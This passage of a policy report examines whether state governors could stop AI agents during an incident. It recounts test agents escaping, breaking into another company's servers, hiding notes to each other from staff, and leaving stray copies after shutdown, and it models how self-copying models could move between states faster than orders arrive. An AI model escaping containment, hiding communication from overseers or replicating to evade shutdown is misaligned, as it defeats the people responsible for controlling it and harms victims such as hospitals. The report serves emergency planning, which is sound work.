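Courts have distinguished federal encouragement from a federal order. In April 2020, after COVID-19 outbreaks had closed several large meatpacking plants, President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act to keep such plants open. Tyson Foods later argued that it had been acting under federal direction when workers caught the virus. Federal appeals courts rejected the argument in 2021 and 2022, partly because officials had encouraged the company to stay open but had not ordered it to.

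A governor who gets a call from the White House during an AI incident should ask for the written order. If one exists, the governor's lawyers can check which customers it covers. An order to keep a model running for the military would not necessarily protect an account being used to attack the state's hospitals, and the company could suspend that account while still serving the Pentagon.

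## Testing the powers against three incidents

A governor can have clear legal authority over an AI system and still act too late. This section traces three imagined incidents hour by hour to show how the time is spent. Hour 0 is when AI agents first run a command on a victim's computers. Some of the times come from real events, and the rest are assumptions.

### The company cooperates

Suppose agents escape from a test at a California developer and break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in July. The developer is willing to stop them once it knows about the break-in. The table compares the July dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, with a hypothetical response by a state that has an officer on duty all night and a contact at every large developer. California and Virginia have only begun to arrange anything like that.

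| Step | July 2026 | Prepared state (assumed after hour 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run their first command on the victim's servers | July 11 | Hour 0 |
| Agents control several groups of servers | Within 13 hours | Hour 13 |
| Detection by the victim | By July 16 | Hour 24 |
| Notice to officials | Hugging Face told local police, on a date not made public | Hour 26 |
| Decision to send the evidence to every large developer | No public sign of one | Hour 28 |
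| Developer recognizes its own agents | July 20 | Hour 40 |
| Order | None | None needed |
| Execution: developer stops the test runs | July 19 and 20 | Hour 46 |
| Effect: every known copy of the model is off | July 23, then one more copy on July 29 | Hour 112 |

The prepared state finds the developer about a week sooner than anyone did in July. The 12 hours allowed for the developers to search their records may be more than they need. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. When the two companies compared findings on July 20, Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. An official who had passed that name to OpenAI's security staff on July 17 might have saved three days.

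The assumption about detection is shakier. It fits a victim like Hugging Face, whose AI tools reconstructed the attack in hours, but not the organizations that did not notice Anthropic's models breaking into their systems.

Even the prepared state would act too late to protect the first victim, because the agents controlled several groups of servers 11 hours before anyone noticed them. It could have protected the next victim, and it would also have had a good chance of preventing the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19.

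Turning off every copy took OpenAI much longer than stopping the test runs, even though it owned the files and had strong reason to hurry. The company reported the whole family of models shut down three days after it recognized its agents, then found a stray copy six days later.

### The company refuses, or has lost control

Now suppose that at hour 40 the evidence points to the developer, but its lawyers insist the traffic is not the developer's. Or suppose the developer admits the agents are its own, but they have locked its engineers out of a cluster.

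| Step | Company refuses | Company has lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and notice | Hours 24 to 26 | Hours 24 to 26 |
| Evidence identifies the developer | Hour 40 | Hour 40 |
| Decision | Hour 45, when a four-hour deadline expires | Hour 41, when the company asks for help |
| Emergency declaration and order | Hour 47 | Hour 43 |
| Execution | Company sues at hour 49, a judge backs the state at hour 73, and engineers comply | Police secure the building at hour 47, and technicians unplug its network lines |
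| Effect | Attack stops at hour 77 | Attack stops at hour 49, if the agents run only there |

All the times after hour 40 are assumptions, though some have support. Lawyers can draft a declaration in an hour or two, and a federal judge ruled on Louisville's drive-in Easter service the day after the church sued. A judge might side with the company, in which case the order fails.

The most optimistic assumption is that the order comes two hours after the decision. Suisun City took 29 hours to declare an emergency over an attack on its own network. At that pace, the refusing company would stop at hour 104. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took six days to restrict Waymo.

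Cutting the electricity would not be quicker. A site with 48 hours of generator fuel that lost grid power at hour 47 would run until at least hour 95.

If the developer rents its machines, the state has a faster route through their owner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Oracle as the owner of the data center in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. An owner like Oracle could isolate the machines within hours of seeing the evidence, without waiting for the judge. It would be acting against a very large customer, so it would want the governor's order first.

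### Where the computers are

A governor's order is easiest to enforce on machines inside the state, so its effect depends on how much of the country's computing is there. Nobody publishes a complete count, but data centers' electricity use is a fair substitute. They drew about 64.4 gigawatts (GW) from the US grid in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The table uses that total, 2025 levels for Virginia, Texas and Georgia inferred from S&P's growth forecasts, and an earlier S&P forecast for the other states.

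| State | Data center grid power, 2025 | Share of US | Still running if only this state shuts down every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 13.0 GW | 20% | 80% |
| Texas | 9.9 GW | 15% | 85% |
| Oregon | Just over 4 GW | 6% | 94% |
| Ohio | About 3 GW | 5% | 95% |
| Georgia | 3.0 GW | 5% | 95% |
| California | 2.3 to 3.2 GW | About 4% | About 96% |
| Virginia, Texas and Oregon together | About 27 GW | 42% | 58% |

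If Virginia, Texas and Oregon, the three states with the most data center capacity, shut down all their data centers, more than half of the country's capacity would keep running. With California instead of Oregon, about 60 percent would. Estimates from the market researcher DC Byte would not change these results much. They put Virginia higher, at 24 percent, and Texas at the same 15 percent, according to TechRepublic's *Why Texas is Dominating as a Site for AI Factories*.

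California had 277 operating data centers in February 2026, nearly as many as Texas, according to Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*. Its share is small because its sites are mostly smaller and developers have put their biggest AI sites elsewhere.

These figures include ordinary cloud services and, in Texas, a good deal of cryptocurrency mining. But the five largest AI sites, according to Epoch AI, are in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia, with none in Virginia or California. The Texas site has 21 percent of the five sites' combined computing power.

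State shutdown orders could leave most or all of a single developer's listed computing power running. Five operating US sites on Epoch AI's list serve OpenAI, some of them shared with Microsoft. Texas could turn off the Abilene site, which has about 40 percent of their computing power. None of the sites listed for Anthropic is in Virginia, Texas or California, so orders from all three governors would not affect them. The list leaves out smaller sites and much of the cloud, where either company may also run models.

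New construction will spread capacity further. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data* (2026) found that hyperscale capacity in Texas, meaning capacity at the sites of the largest cloud and internet companies, had grown 71 percent in a year. Texas and the Midwest had a third of US hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 and will get 53 percent of new hyperscale capacity over the next few years, according to Synergy's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland*.

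### How fast work moves and attacks spread

Operators design large online services to survive the loss of a site. Netflix said in 2018 that it could move all its users out of one cloud region in about seven minutes, down from 45. An AI service that already runs in several regions can redirect its users about as quickly, but the remaining sites may not have enough spare chips to serve everyone at full speed.

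Starting the model somewhere new takes slightly longer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. Copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes roughly 13 minutes. Finding free machines and loading the model onto them might take another hour.

Recent AI-run attacks have spread on a similar scale. The malicious package that one of Anthropic's models published ran on 15 systems within about an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents installed a script that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and starting from one machine, they gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Even if a governor signs an order two hours after deciding to act, which is fast for a government, the model could have moved to another state by then.

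### Copies in several states and abroad

Suppose 100 copies of a model are attacking hospitals from rented machines, and nobody can recall them all. Criminals may have launched them from an open-weight model, or a model may have copied itself. Assume that 60 copies are in the United States, spread among the states in proportion to data center power, and 40 are abroad. Assume too, very generously, that investigators can find every copy in a state that acts.

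| Time | Step | Copies still running |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The attack begins | 100 |
| Hours 24 to 26 | Detection by a hospital group, and notice to the state | 100 |
| Hour 40 | Investigators trace the traffic to rented machines | 100 |
| Hour 42 | Virginia's governor decides and signs an order | 100 |
| Hour 46 | Execution: Virginia's data centers isolate the copies | 88 |
| Hour 70 | Texas and Oregon carry out matching orders | 75 |
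| About day 20 | Every other state has done the same | 40 |
| Later | Foreign governments and companies act, or do not | 40 or fewer |

The 20-day figure comes from the pandemic. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on March 19, 2020, and the last of more than 40 such orders took effect almost three weeks later. A few states never issued one.

The table overstates what the states could achieve, because the remaining copies would start new ones. If 75 copies can start 25 more within an hour or two, the total would be back at 100 before the governors finished their calls. States would have to act at almost the same time, or cut off the accounts and payments that let the copies rent new machines.

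Cloud companies have fewer legal powers than a state but could do more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 57 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group. If the 100 copies were spread the same way, those three companies could suspend 57 of them, in every state and abroad, within hours of getting good evidence. Attackers would probably favor smaller providers that check their customers less carefully, so the real number would be lower.

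Copies that aren't on any list would be the hardest to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concluded that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward if they stay in data centers, but that tracking down rogue ones elsewhere could be "effectively impossible". It lists shutting down parts of the electrical grid among more drastic measures for further research, but no governor would do that on present evidence.

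### How states could act together

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, the mutual aid agreement that Congress approved in 1996, covers man-made disasters and "technological hazard" as well as storms, so an AI incident should qualify. The governor of the affected state must first declare an emergency. Officials can then ask other states for help by phone, and confirm the request in writing within 30 days. The requesting state pays the costs, takes on legal responsibility for the visiting responders' work, and must treat their professional licenses as valid.

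In an AI incident the compact could bring in nurses, or specialists to rebuild a county's servers. It has several gaps:

- It does not make one state's order binding in another, or oblige any state to issue a matching one.
- A state may keep its people at home if it needs them.
- Visiting officers cannot make arrests unless the host state specifically allows it.
- It does not give anyone power over a private company, or supply the AI engineers whom most states do not employ.

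Courts do not fill the first gap. They must generally respect other states' final judgments, but a judge's emergency order is usually temporary rather than final.

Governors can get around this by issuing parallel orders, each binding in its own state. In the best example, which took one day, the governors of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut jointly announced on March 16, 2020, that they would close restaurant dining rooms, bars, gyms and cinemas at 8 p.m. that day. The three governed neighboring states, were already in daily contact, and were closing the same ordinary businesses.

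Orders about data centers have moved more slowly. Texas ordered its audit of new projects on August 3 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026), almost three weeks after New York paused permits. Jones Day (2026) treats the two orders as part of a bipartisan shift among the states, but nothing suggests that the governors coordinated them.

The Texas order shows how quickly a state can get the bodies it controls to act. On the day the governor gave his instructions, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the grid operator's statement that it would postpone a planning study already under way. A group of governors could act about as quickly by agreeing in advance on the text of a model order and the evidence that would justify signing it.

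One state may be enough to put pressure on a company's headquarters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, and Amazon and Microsoft in Washington State. Those two states have a modest share of the country's data centers, but their officials are close to the people who can suspend accounts on most of the world's hyperscale capacity. That makes them more useful in an emergency than the governors of Virginia and Texas. Officials could phone a company and ask it to act without facing the constitutional objections, which courts have yet to settle, to a headquarters order that reached machines in other states.

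### Who would respond first

One reason to expect states to respond first is that victims turn to local and state authorities for help. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the July attack to local police before it knew who was behind it. A hospital whose records disappeared overnight would call the county and the state health department, and its patients would need to be moved whether or not anyone found the model. Governors already command the agencies that would help, and California's governor could have a shutdown power before any federal official does.

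The July incident also supports the view that only companies or the federal government could act in time, because better monitoring in June would have achieved more than any order in July. OpenAI's own staff had the early warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes on a hidden message board since May, and The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff did not notice for weeks. On June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, a security tool flagged their activity, but OpenAI's responders advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have caught the behavior, but it had not applied them to these tests.

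The argument for federal action is geographic. A president can issue one instruction for the whole country and ask foreign governments to act on machines abroad, whereas fifty governors might issue contradictory orders, or none. Even the 2025 takedown of the Lumma malware needed a federal court and police in Europe and Japan.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. States will very likely be the first to help victims, and a cooperative developer will almost certainly be the first to stop its own model. The rest of their disagreement depends on a few facts.

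One factor is how long the operator stays unknown. Until someone identifies whose system is attacking, a federal official has no more power to stop it than a governor does. Either could send the victims' logs to every developer, though a federal agency would probably have contacts at more companies.

A state's power to make a developer stop a system in the middle of an attack matters only if the developer refuses to, and there is no public record of one refusing. Commercial pressure could lead a developer to refuse once its model earns billions of dollars a month.

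The number of places where the model runs matters most. If it runs in one building, the state where that building is can stop it. If it runs on several companies' machines in many states, the cloud companies can do more than any governor. Once copies exist abroad and outside anyone's control, only the federal government has a real channel to the other countries involved, and it may not succeed either.

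### What a shutdown costs

An order to stop a model also stops everyone who depends on it. A governor should compare the two harms before signing, even roughly. The order is worthwhile if

*chance that it works × hours of attack it prevents × harm per hour of attack*

is greater than

*hours of shutdown × harm per hour to dependent services.*

In an example with invented figures, an attack costs hospitals $5 million an hour, and an order has an even chance of ending it 20 hours sooner, for an expected benefit of $50 million. If withdrawing the whole model costs its other customers $1 million an hour for three days, the harm is $72 million, which exceeds the expected benefit. Suspending only the attacking account and a few innocent ones might cost $20,000 an hour, or about $1.4 million over the same three days, so the narrow order is clearly better.

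A comparison in dollars leaves out the worst harms on both sides, since an attack on a hospital can kill people and so can switching off a system that checks drug doses. It is still useful because officials have to consider how likely the order is to work. Shutting down one state's data centers is a poor choice against a model that runs everywhere, because an attack may need only a few machines and would continue on the other 80 or 90 percent of the country's capacity. Meanwhile, a local pharmacy or dispatch center with no second site would lose service completely.

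A sweeping order can also damage the grid. According to the Belfer Center, the sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand in Northern Virginia in 2024 risked cascading outages. Disconnecting every data center in the state would remove more than eight times as much. *Powering Intelligence*, a report by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues for the electric industry's research institute EPRI, estimates that data centers use over a fifth of Virginia's electricity, a larger share than in any other state.

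Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that preparation lowers the cost of a shutdown and makes officials more willing to order one. He recommends separate plans for two kinds of incident. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, he favors automatic circuit breakers that officials set up in advance and can reset quickly, like those that halt trading when the stock market falls. For a system that actively resists control, he favors increasingly severe steps that officials authorize one at a time. A state could require the utilities and hospitals it regulates to prepare the first kind of plan now.

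Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting shutdown restrictions before removing the threat would bring back the original danger, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies behind. In July, ten days passed between OpenAI's alert and the discovery of its last stray copy. At $1 million an hour, keeping a widely used model off for that long would cost its customers $240 million. A governor would face strong pressure to restore it before anyone could be sure the search was complete.
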